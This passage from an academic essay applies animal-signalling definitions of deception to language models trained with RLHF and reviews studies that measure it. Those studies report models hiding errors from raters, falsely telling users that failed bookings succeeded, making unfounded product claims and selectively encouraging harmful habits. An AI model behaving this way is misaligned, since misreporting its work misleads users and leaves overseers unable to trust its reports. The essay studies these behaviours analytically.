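A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists, so a thing can have a function without performing it. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping. Likewise, a signal can have the function of misinforming on an occasion when it misinforms nobody. This is a failed attempt at deception, because it meets the first condition (having the function of misinforming) but not the second (actually misinforming someone). Artiga and Paternotte add the second condition because they think "deceive"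 is like "convince", which applies only when the attempt succeeds.

Here is how the approaches classify the bluffs and the false alarms. The expectation column treats the animals as if they had beliefs:

| | Skyrms, single occasion | Skyrms, on average | Expectation | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff works | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Intruder saw her moult and attacks | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive, unless she is sure he saw | Failed attempt |
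| Bluff misleads him but he attacks | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Intruder retreats but loses nothing | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Startled lookout happens to find food | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |

When the bluff misleads the intruder but he attacks anyway, it performs the function of misinforming him and fails only to achieve the further aim of driving him away. Similarly, a heart can pump well in an animal that dies of something else. This answer assumes that a misleading change in probabilities is enough for a misinformative state. Artiga and Paternotte later required a false representation, which an intruder who thinks the resident equally likely to be weak or strong may not have. They acknowledge that a false forecast may only make us more confident that it will rain, and they leave open whether raising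 the probability of a false representation should be enough.

It is also hard to say which trait has the function. Artiga and Paternotte say that a capuchin's mistaken alarm isn't deceptive, because alarm calls persist as a result of having carried information about predators often enough. But a dishonest capuchin gives the same call. To count its call as deceptive, we have to treat giving the alarm to get at food as a separate trait with its own history. Similarly, the opportunistic lookout's habit of calling near food could have the function of misinforming, although the sharp call itself doesn't. So the function belongs to a rule for using a signal, and we need to know which rule produced a particular call. If a pigeon startles the opportunist just as she notices some food, we can't determine which rule produced her call, even from a complete record of her calls.

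A signal also takes time to acquire a function. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes a predatory firefly that is the first to copy a mating flash, because of a mutation, and the benefit she gains makes the behaviour recur. Her flash misleads the male as thoroughly as her descendants' flashes do, and he is eaten in both cases. But her flash can't have the function of misinforming him, because selection hasn't yet favoured it for that effect. Artiga and Paternotte would have to call it an error, as they do with the mutants in their objection to McWhirter.

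The opposite worry is that deceivers and their victims are in an arms race, so a deceptive trait may never last long enough to acquire a function. Artiga and Paternotte reply that adaptations needn't be old, permanent or universal. Feathers, for example, had the function of regulating temperature before they acquired the function of flight. The reply is convincing, but it relies on recent history, and they admit there is no principled cutoff for what counts as recent.

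Artiga and Paternotte also want to include acts that happen only once, and they object that requiring systematic costs and benefits would exclude such acts. On their account, when Bill Clinton denied having had sexual relations with "that woman", his intention gave the words the function of producing a false belief. He deceived those who believed him and only tried to deceive the rest. Not every functional theorist accepts functions of this kind. Artiga and Paternotte report that Smith (2014), whose account of self-deception resembles theirs, requires anything with a function to be a reproduction of something earlier, and a single intention doesn't meet that requirement.

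If some functions come from intentions, we may have to ask about intentions after all. Suppose Yeroen had never limped to avoid a fight before. His limp would have the function of misinforming Nikkie if he intended that, or if it came from a disposition that learning or selection had favoured for that effect. Otherwise it would be a lucky accident, like the startled lookout's meal. Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), holds that even people can deceive without intending to mislead, or being aware of it, if misleading is the function of what they do. This fits a habit that someone keeps up because it works, but it is hard to see what besides an intention could give a single unprecedented act its function.

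## Treating a language model as a sender

Skyrms's definition covers senders without beliefs or intentions, and language models may be such senders. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adapted Searcy and Nowicki's definition to AI because it is hard to tell whether an AI system intends anything. But a signalling game requires a list of states, signals and payoffs, which anyone applying these definitions to a language model has to choose. Several of these choices affect the result.

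### From training to a signalling game

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. From these choices, developers build a reward model, a program that predicts how much raters would like an output, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. A common assumption, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, also make, is that

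probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B))),

where the values are the rater's own and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better output.

The table shows one way to turn this into a signalling game, with some alternatives:

| Part of the game | Simplest choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the answer is right | How wrong it is, or what the model did to get it |
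| Signal | A class of outputs, such as confident answers | Finer classes, such as confident answers with a citation |
| Receiver | The rater in training, the user afterwards | The reward model, or another AI system |
| Sender's payoff | Reward | A goal given in the prompt, or one inferred from behaviour |
| Receiver's payoff | The value of acting on the answer | The value of having accurate beliefs |

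The signal has to be a class of outputs because a language model rarely produces the same text twice, and a text that occurs only once has no useful frequency.

A language model may have no indication of whether its answer is right, whereas the lookout in a flock can see whether there is a hawk. A signalling game can still represent the model as a sender, because a sender's strategy reflects its mistakes as well as its policy. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, which a mixed strategy can represent.

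The receiver is harder to identify. A rater's approval produces the reward, but the rater may lose nothing by approving a wrong answer. A user who later relies on that answer may lose a great deal, but usually provides no reward. Skyrms's definition requires a single receiver whose response benefits the sender and harms the receiver. To apply it, we have to assume that raters judge answers as users would.

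### A model that learns to sound confident

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are right, and that it always states right answers confidently. At first it states a quarter of its wrong answers confidently and hedges the rest. Raters approve confident answers and reject hedged ones, so training makes the model more confident until it states every answer confidently. (The numbers are only illustrative, and training here changes how the model states its answers but not which ones are right.) The probability that a confident answer is right is then

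before training: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.857

after training: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

Before training, a confident wrong answer lowers the probability of the true state (that the answer is wrong) from 0.4 to 0.143. This is misinformation under Skyrms's clause, and misleading under every scoring rule. Training makes the model confident about everything, so a confident wrong answer then leaves that probability at 0.4. The signal carries no information and therefore can't misinform, so by this standard training has eliminated the misleading signals.

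That result is strange if the receivers haven't noticed the change, because a rater who still believes that confident answers are right 85.7% of the time is now wrong about them far more often. To measure the harm, suppose the receiver gains 1 by acting on a right answer, loses 2 by acting on a wrong one, and gets 0 by ignoring an answer. The model gets a reward of 1 whenever the receiver is willing to act.

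| | No answers | Before training | After training, receiver adjusts | After training, receiver does not adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers stated confidently, as a share of all answers | | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Receiver's probability that a confident answer is right | | 0.857 | 0.6 | 0.857 |
| Average logarithmic inaccuracy | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.26 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
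| Model's average reward | | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver who doesn't adjust is less accurate and gets a lower payoff than if the model had said nothing. This can't happen to a receiver whose beliefs match the posteriors.

Whether the trained model misleads anyone therefore depends on whether we use the posterior or the receiver's credence. The posterior is the right measure of how much evidence the model's confidence provides. But Skyrms needed it to define deception because bacteria have no credences. When the receivers are people, we can ask them what they believe, so their credence seems the better choice for language models.

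### Receivers who do not adjust

A receiver who tracked the model's accuracy would stop acting on confident answers once fewer than two-thirds of them were right, which happens when the model states more than 75% of its wrong answers confidently. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the confident wrong answer is a non-maintaining use of the signal, and it should be self-limiting.

There are two reasons to expect the limit to fail. If developers build a reward model from ratings of early outputs and don't collect new ones, it will keep rewarding confidence no matter how unreliable confidence becomes as a sign of accuracy. Users may also rarely find out which answers were wrong. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly argues that too many deceptive signals from AI developers should destroy the public's trust, but that deception can persist if the public misjudges how likely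 it is.

Lang and colleagues studied raters who see only part of what a model does. Their partial view matters because, as Ward et al. proved for their functional definition of deception, one agent can't deceive another about a variable the other observes. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a model has to install software and can hide error messages, and the raters see only the log. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the raters can't tell whether the model never attempted it or failed and hid the errors. If they think hiding is unlikely enough, RLHF teaches the model to hide errors.

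Lang and colleagues call the general problem "deceptive inflation". A model shows it, compared with some reference model, if

1. raters overestimate the value of its behaviour by more, on average, and
2. its behaviour looks better to them, on average.

Only overestimates count in the first condition, so underestimating some outputs doesn't cancel out overestimating others. Lang and colleagues prove a result about RLHF that holds when what the raters see depends only on what happened, not on chance. If the model that looks best to raters isn't really the best, and the best model doesn't look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation or "overjustification" compared with the best model. Overjustification means giving up real performance to avoid being underestimated.

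In the confident-answer example, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Raters who don't adjust value every confident answer at 0.857. Their average overestimate rises from 0.086 before training to 0.343 afterwards, and the average value they assign rises from 0.6 to 0.857. The trained model shows deceptive inflation compared with the original, even though just as many of its answers are right. Raters who knew the new strategy would value each answer at 0.6, so the trained model would look no better than the original and the second condition would fail. Lang and colleagues likewise find that raters estimate a model's performance correctly on average if they know its strategy exactly and reason perfectly, but they consider such raters unrealistic.

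### Choosing the states and finding the prior

We could use more states than "right" and "wrong". Suppose half of the wrong answers contain an error that raters would spot, and the other half one that they would miss. The model learns to hedge when the error is easy to spot and to sound confident when it is hidden.

| | Right | Hidden error | Visible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
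| After a confident answer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

When a confident answer contains a hidden error, it raises the probability of the true state from 0.20 to 0.25, so it doesn't mislead on the logarithmic rule, though it does on the Brier rule. If we count all errors as one state, the answer lowers the probability of "wrong" from 0.4 to 0.25 and misleads on both rules. As with the weak mantis shrimps, a single state seems better, because users lose as much from one kind of error as from the other. Otherwise a model could avoid counting as misleading by making only hidden errors.

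Lang and colleagues observe that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what they expect about the features that matter for reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, divide the state into yes-or-no features, such as whether a house for sale has a garage. The speaker can describe each feature truly, describe it falsely or leave it out. They measure "belief misalignment" as

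(distance of the listener's beliefs from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages from the speaker,

where the distance is the sum of the errors on all the features. This is the accuracy test applied to credences instead of posteriors. With a single feature, it classes the same messages as misleading as any scoring rule would. With several, correcting a trivial error can offset a misleading claim about something important, since every feature has the same weight.

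This approach requires knowing what the listener believes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues ask another language model to state the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation. This is practical, but it measures a second model's predictions of people's beliefs rather than the beliefs themselves. When they need to model the listener's reasoning, they assume a listener who assigns each statement the same high probability of being true, regardless of how often the speaker has been wrong.

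The prior also depends on which questions users ask. If they ask harder questions and the original model gets only 30% of them right, its confident answers are right 63% of the time instead of 86%, although it signals exactly as before. A rater who formed an impression of the model on easy questions would be misled about the hard ones, even if the model had no further training.

### Reward as the sender's benefit

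Kenton and colleagues think a benefit clause is easier to apply to AI than to animals, because developers design the reward and can record it, whereas biologists have to infer benefit from fitness, which is hard to measure. Their definition, like Searcy and Nowicki's, requires the sender to benefit but doesn't require the receiver to lose, so white lies count as deception. Because they want AI systems to cooperate with people, Kenton and colleagues also count withholding a signal, which Searcy and Nowicki do not.

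We need a baseline to interpret a recorded reward, because comparisons between outputs determine their values only up to an added constant. In the confident-answer example, the choice of baseline hardly matters. A confident wrong answer gets 1, and the model would get 0 by hedging or if the rater knew that the answer was wrong. The choice matters more when the truth is hard to get across. Suppose a question has no answer, and raters who knew this would give a reward of 1 to a model that said so. Most raters take such a reply for evasion and give it 0.2, but they give an invented answer 0.8. The model therefore gets more by inventing an answer than by telling the truth, but less than it would get if the raters knew the truth. Under Skyrms's full-information baseline, the invented answer would not count as deceptive, and neither would the signal of the female with only two signals who passes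 for terrestrial.

Once developers stop training a model, its outputs usually bring it no reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest defining benefit instead by the objective the model seems to pursue in unfamiliar situations. A second option is to supply the payoffs, as Taylor and Bergen (2025) do by testing language models in simple games, similar to the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a communication stage. A third is to define benefit by what was rewarded in training, as functional accounts define it by what natural selection favoured. If a model sounds confident because raters rewarded confidence, its strategy persists because of how receivers responded, even if nobody rewards it now. This seems the most natural reading for models trained with RLHF, and developers have better records of training than biologists have of evolution.

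Or we could drop the sender's benefit. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, measure deception by the listener's regret:

regret = listener's expected reward without the messages − expected reward with them.

The printed formula has the terms in the opposite order, but the accompanying text is clear that positive regret means deception. A user who doesn't adjust to the always-confident model has an average regret of 0.2, so the model is deceptive. The original model had an average regret of −0.4, which counts as altruistic, although each confident wrong answer lowered the user's payoff by 2.

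The listener's reward can be defined by her practical outcomes or by the accuracy of her beliefs. In a study with 50 participants, people's ratings of deceptiveness correlated more strongly with damage to beliefs than with practical losses in all three scenarios. In the house-selling scenario, the correlations were 0.67 for damage to beliefs and 0.34 for practical losses, and combining the two measures raised the correlation only to 0.70. This is some evidence that people judge deception mainly by its effect on beliefs, and it fits Fallis and Lewis's decision to leave harm out of their definition.

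### Honest error and intention

A model can give a false answer because its training data contained the same mistake. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception. He argues that we can't identify deceit from outcomes alone. This is a good objection to counting false statements, but it doesn't affect Skyrms's definition, because the report is independent of the trade and so doesn't change the probability of a trade.

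Shkolnikov also proposes a way to distinguish error from strategic falsehood. A model that traded can protect its gains by falsely denying it, but a model that didn't trade gains nothing by falsely confessing. A model that favours falsehood equally in both cases is merely inaccurate, whereas favouring it only when it benefits is evidence that the gain from misleading affects what the model says. The same comparison distinguishes the opportunistic lookout, who calls more often when there is food to take, from the jumpy one. Shkolnikov reserves "deceit" for cases that also involve an intent to mislead.

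Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, offer a definition based on animal signalling theory that doesn't require intent. A signal is deceptive if

1. the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential gain,
2. the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and
3. that belief differs from the sender's belief, whether or not it is false.

The third condition excludes a model that passes on its own mistake, but it does so by attributing beliefs to the sender, which functional definitions were supposed to avoid. Taken literally, the conditions also classify some honest senders as deceptive. A model might correct a user's mistake, fail to convince him and still get a good rating for being polite. The survey's surrounding discussion avoids this result by requiring the signal to cause the belief, but that discussion refers to false beliefs,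 which doesn't match the third condition.

The survey's tests for separating deception from error are more useful. A deceptive signal should become more likely as its benefit to the sender increases, recur in similar situations, and change what the receiver believes and does. The always-confident model easily passes the second test, and it passes the third with users who trust confident answers more than hedged ones. It passes the first only if we look at its training, because by the end of training it is equally confident regardless of how much it would benefit.

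Other researchers have kept intention in the definition of deception but defined it by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if the proposition is false, the target believes it, the sender doesn't, and the sender intentionally causes the target's decision. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would act differently if it observed the proposition to be false. Roughly, a sender intends an outcome if it would be willing to choose a different strategy if that outcome were guaranteed anyway.

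*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls the definition functional because of these behavioural tests. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a system without beliefs can't really mislead, but it also holds that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps to predict its behaviour. Both positions therefore rely on behaviour, which makes them closer than the labels "functional" and "intentional" suggest.

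Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and always defends its position, although a weak sender would rather retreat if it could do so without being attacked. The target attacks only senders that retreat. Since strong and weak senders both defend, defending carries no information, and the probability that the sender is strong stays at 0.9. Under the accuracy test, a weak sender therefore doesn't mislead the target. But the target acts as though the sender were strong, so under the restated definition the target has a false belief and the weak sender has deceived it.

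The table applies the definitions to a wrong answer from the always-confident model, given to a user who still trusts confident answers as much as before:

| | Must the sender gain? | Must the receiver lose? | Is the wrong answer deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | Yes | Yes | No, because the posterior equals the prior |
| Kenton and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sahbane and colleagues | No, but it must intend the response | No | Yes, if being retrained counts as choosing a different strategy |
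| Lang and colleagues | Yes, compared with a reference model | No | The model as a whole shows deceptive inflation |
| Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, at least potentially | No | Only if the model itself "believes" that the answer is wrong |

If the user has adjusted and ignores the answer, it isn't deceptive on any of these definitions. Suppose instead that he loses only 1, rather than 2, when he acts on a wrong answer, so that a 60% chance of being right is good enough. He then acts on every confident answer, knowing how often they are wrong. Each wrong answer still deceives him on the definition that Sahbane and colleagues restate, because he acts as though it were right, but it doesn't on the accuracy test, because he knew the risk.

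## What experiments on trained language models have measured

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have trained language models to please real or simulated people, then checked whether the models had become more misleading. Some counted false statements, some recorded how often raters approved wrong answers, and one estimated a listener's beliefs before and after a conversation. None of these studies was designed around Skyrms's definition, so it isn't obvious which of its clauses the results support. The models are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the measured rates shouldn't be taken as rates for current systems.

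### Raters and listeners

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a model that imitated human judgements on this task in one run, and from a model built on general user preferences in another. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

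Afterwards, 35 raters had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs for 250 questions per task and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
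| Answers, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

In the first row, raters were wrong about which of two answers was right 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so some of these errors are doubts about a right answer rather than belief in a wrong one. The figures compare two versions of a model, but the accuracy test would require the raters' verdicts on the same questions with no argument to read. The raters also stated their confidence, but the payment scheme discouraged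 "not sure", and Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities.

The 2025 study of dialogue by Abdulhai and colleagues compares a listener's beliefs before and after a conversation, though the listener is a language model and another model estimates its beliefs. Eight models played a house seller, a nutritionist, a charity worker or a bargainer in more than 24,000 conversations. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with the listener's loss of accuracy and at 0.67 with the share of messages that a language model judged deceptive.

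A sample conversation shows how far these measures can diverge. A shopper asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The agent never makes a clearly false claim, and the judge finds no deception. But the shopper ends up with false beliefs about three of the laptop's five features.

According to the abstract, models deceive in about 26% of their turns even when their instructions seem harmless. This figure matches the average of the judge's counts over the four tasks, and the judge had to decide whether each response was intended to deceive. It therefore measures apparent intention, not any change in the listener's beliefs.

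The belief scores are harder to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. In the house-selling task, the raw scores ranged from about −1, for a buyer who had become much better informed, to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a conversation that left the buyer's accuracy unchanged would score 0.67. Without instructions to deceive, seven of the eight models scored between 0.20 and 0.49, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.67. Under linear rescaling, these scores mean that most models left buyers better informed on average. The reported 235% increase in deception from the base 70B model to its instruction-tuned version would then be a change from informing buyers to leaving their accuracy roughly unchanged.

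House selling was also the only task in which instruction tuning, which the researchers treat as including RLHF, raised the scores of the two Llama models. In the other three tasks, their scores fell or stayed the same.

Another reason for caution is that a measure of deception should rise when a model is told to lie, but Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score fell in the house-selling task. It scored 0.47 when told to lie, 0.68 with neutral instructions and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models overcompensated when told to be honest. It seems at least as likely that the estimates of the listener's beliefs are unreliable.

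*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested whether language models respond to each other's messages in games where they exchanged strings of numbers. The researchers measured the mutual information between a receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message it received, then compared this with the value after shuffling messages between runs. The actions depended on the messages, even when the instructions didn't present the numbers as communication, but not on random noise in the same format. The same calculation, with the state in place of the action, would measure how much the messages reveal about the state.

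### What the claims are worth as evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a shopping assistant's claims before and after RLHF aimed at users' immediate satisfaction, in enough detail to calculate posteriors. A user wants a product with a certain feature. In 1,200 scenarios the assistant knows that the cheapest product has the feature, in another 1,200 it knows that the product lacks it, and in another 1,200 it has no information about the feature. Another language model classifies what the assistant tells the user.

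The table shows how often the assistant (based on Llama-3-8b) claims that the product has the feature. It also shows how probable each state of the assistant's information is given that claim, calculated with Bayes' rule and a prior of 0.333 for each row.

| What the assistant knows | Makes the claim, before RLHF | Makes the claim, after RLHF | Probability given the claim, before RLHF | Probability given the claim, after RLHF |
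|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 0.728 | 0.391 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 0.174 | 0.338 |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 0.098 | 0.271 |

Liang and colleagues count the claim as deceptive in the last two rows, so by their measure RLHF made deception several times more common. But each false claim also became less misleading, because false claims became so common. When the assistant knows that the feature is absent, the claim lowers the posterior probability of the true state to 0.098 before training but only to 0.271 afterwards.

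When the assistant knows nothing either way, the claim no longer misleads on the accuracy test, because it raises the probability of the true state from 0.333 to 0.338. It also slightly improves the Brier score. If we group the last two rows as "the assistant doesn't know of the feature", the claim does mislead, because it lowers the probability of that combined state from 0.667 to 0.609.

Training reduces the information that the assistant's answers, taken together, carry about what it knows from 0.47 bits to 0.11. A buyer who received no answers would have an average inaccuracy of 1.58 on the logarithmic rule. The untrained assistant lowers this to 1.11. The trained assistant lowers it only to 1.48 for a buyer who has learned how often such claims are unfounded, and raises it to 1.79 for one who trusts them as much as before. The always-confident model was an invented example of this pattern.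 Here the pattern appears in a real model's output, although the buyers' beliefs are still hypothetical.

### What the sender gains and the receiver loses

The raters approved wrong outputs more often after training, and their approval is a reasonable measure of the sender's gain. As receivers, the raters earned $3 for a correct judgement about an answer and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so the rise in their error rate cost them roughly 23 cents per question compared with the untrained model. This figure doesn't measure what someone who relied on the answers would have lost.

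In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked an assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

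It is less clear whether these simulated users lose anything. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. But the researchers had set up the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it and could give higher ratings later in the conversation. If we treat the ratings as the users' payoffs, the assistant helped them, so we need a standard of welfare from outside the game to say that it harmed them.

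El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for simulated audiences and report the sender's gain and the misleading content together:

| Setting | Gain to the sender | Change in misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

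These increases appeared even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. However, training might have made the sales pitches both livelier and less accurate, and the liveliness alone could have produced the extra sales. To show that the sender benefits from misleading, we would have to compare deceptive and honest pitches of similar quality for the same product.

Abdulhai and colleagues found that a house-selling dialogue model could leave buyers with more accurate beliefs than an ordinary instruction-tuned model did, while earning almost the same task reward. The ordinary model had a misalignment score of 0.49 and a task reward of 0.53, while a model that learned by imitating a filtered set of conversations had a misalignment score of 0.25 and a task reward of 0.52. A third model, trained to keep the buyer's beliefs accurate, had the lowest misalignment score, 0.11, but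 also the lowest task reward, 0.40.

### More persuasive or more deceptive?

Training may only have made the models more persuasive, whether they were right or wrong. A model that learns to argue well for every answer will win approval for more of its wrong answers, even though it argues the same way when it is right.

We can partly test this with the raters' results. A rater's error is either the approval of a wrong output or the rejection of a right one. If the share of right outputs stays the same, it follows that

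change in approvals of right outputs = (change in all approvals − change in errors) / 2,

and the rest of the change in approvals comes from wrong outputs. In percentage points of all outputs, this gives:

| | Approvals of right outputs | Approvals of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Answers, general reward | +1.0 | +8.4 |
| Programs | about 0 | about +14 |

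(If the share of correct outputs actually rose by 2 points, the left column should be 1 point higher and the right column 1 point lower.) Nearly all the extra approval went to incorrect outputs. Approval of correct outputs could also have risen, since raters seem to have rejected over 30% of the correct programs before training. So the training did not make all outputs equally convincing.

The training could still have taught the model a single habit that it applied everywhere. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater tried, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of a rater's tests. Right programs pass such tests anyway, so a model that learned only to pass simple tests would have its wrong programs approved more often, with no change for its right ones. Something similar may have happened with the arguments, since those for wrong answers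 were often self-contradictory before training and more consistent afterwards.

After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made errors harder to spot. We need to compare the model's right and wrong programs for the same problem, so that difficulty doesn't affect the result. This would show whether the model writes this way only when there is an error to hide or has simply adopted a worse style. One could count fabricated quotations in the arguments in the same way.

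A model can hide its errors selectively only if something inside it distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues applied a classifier that reads internal activity to the model trained with RLHF, and it detected flawed programs little better than chance. A similar classifier had almost perfectly detected the flawed programs of a model with a deliberately planted fault. We would expect the weaker result if nothing inside the RLHF model distinguished its right programs from its wrong ones, although the classifier may have missed a difference that was there.

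The shopping assistant is a better test, because the experimenters controlled what it knew. Multiple-choice questions about the feature suggested that training hadn't confused the assistant about the facts so much as weakened the link between what it knew and what it claimed. That counts against honest error. Liang and colleagues measure this link with what they call the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |correlation between the model's belief and its claim|.

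A model scores close to 1 if it makes the same claims whatever it believes. It scores 0 if it is perfectly honest or if it always claims the opposite of what it believes, and the sign of the correlation distinguishes these two cases. The always-confident model is indifferent to the truth in this sense. The trained assistant isn't completely indifferent, since it still claims the feature most often when the feature is there.

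Training multiplied the odds that the assistant would claim the feature by about 6 when it knew the feature was present, 16 when it knew the feature was absent, and 21 when it knew nothing. The factor of 6 depends on a small number of cases in which the assistant failed to claim a feature it knew about, and some of these may be misclassified answers, so this is only modest evidence that training had a stronger effect where the claim was unsupported.

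The best evidence that the sender's gain shapes its behaviour comes from Williams and colleagues. In a setting that resembled therapy, only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It responded differently to two users whose descriptions were almost identical except for their character traits. This selectivity resembles the opportunistic lookout's false alarms, and a general increase in persuasiveness would not produce it. But encouraging a harmful habit doesn't clearly mislead someone about the facts, so the experiment supports the benefit clause better than the misinformation clause.

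When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct outputs instead of raters' approval, the models were correct more often, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than it had under the approval reward. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "not sure". So the errors became persuasive when the reward depended on what raters would approve, rather than through training alone. This roughly meets Birch's condition for what maintains a deceptive strategy.

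### Which clauses each study measured

| | Receiver's accuracy | Gain to the sender | Loss to the receiver | Systematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Human verdicts, compared between models: 18 to 24 points more wrong outputs approved | Approval up 6 to 14 points | Lower pay for the raters | Rates over 250 questions per task |
| Williams and colleagues | Not measured | Higher simulated ratings | Depends on whether ratings count as welfare | Yes, including how behaviour varies with the user |
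| Liang and colleagues | Posteriors can be calculated; false claims when the feature is absent up from 12% to 68% | Satisfaction was the training goal, not measured claim by claim | They report that true but misleading statements became more harmful | Rates for each state, over 3,600 scenarios |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Estimated before and after, with a model as listener | Task reward, for whole conversations | Not separated from the loss of accuracy | Averages over four tasks |
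| El and Zou | Amount of misleading content, up 14% to 189% | Sales, votes and engagement up 5% to 8% | Not among the main results | Rates in three simulated settings |
| *When Numbers Start Talking* | Not measured, but receivers respond to messages | Not linked to misleading messages | Not linked to misleading messages | Tested over repeated runs |

The systematic-use clause is the easiest to test because experimenters can run a model thousands of times. The benefit clause is harder to test because the benefit must come from the misleading signal itself. An experiment could test all four clauses by asking people for their probabilities before and after each message, paying them according to a proper scoring rule, letting them act on the answer, and recording the rewards for each message and for an honest one.

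### Where the definitions disagree

When the trained shopping assistant knows nothing about the feature, it claims 84.5% of the time that the product has it. This claim is misinformation under Skyrms's clause, because it raises the probability that the assistant knows the feature is present from 0.333 to 0.391. It isn't misleading under the accuracy test. It is deceptive under Sobel's definition, because the assistant could have admitted that it didn't know, which would have raised the probability of the true state to 0.57. It also seems deceptive under Birch's definition, provided that buyers respond to the claim because products with the feature have satisfied them.

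Definitions that rely on posteriors have trouble with the false booking confirmation, even though it looks like a much simpler case. The booking tool always fails in that setting, so the probability of failure is 1 both before and after the confirmation. The confirmation therefore can't lower the probability of the truth or raise that of a falsehood. The same thing happened with the kingsnakes once the coral snakes had died out. To get the obvious answer, that the confirmation is deceptive, we have to use the user's own expectations or count bookings made by assistants whose tools work.

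The researchers then tried to prevent the lie by having another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant stopped claiming success but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This would be an improvement if measured by the number of false statements. If the weather really is bad, the question may even make the user's beliefs about the trip more accurate, but the user still doesn't know that the booking failed. On Sobel's definition, the assistant deceives the user about the failure because it could have disclosed it. Fallis and Lewis would instead say that it keeps the user in the dark.
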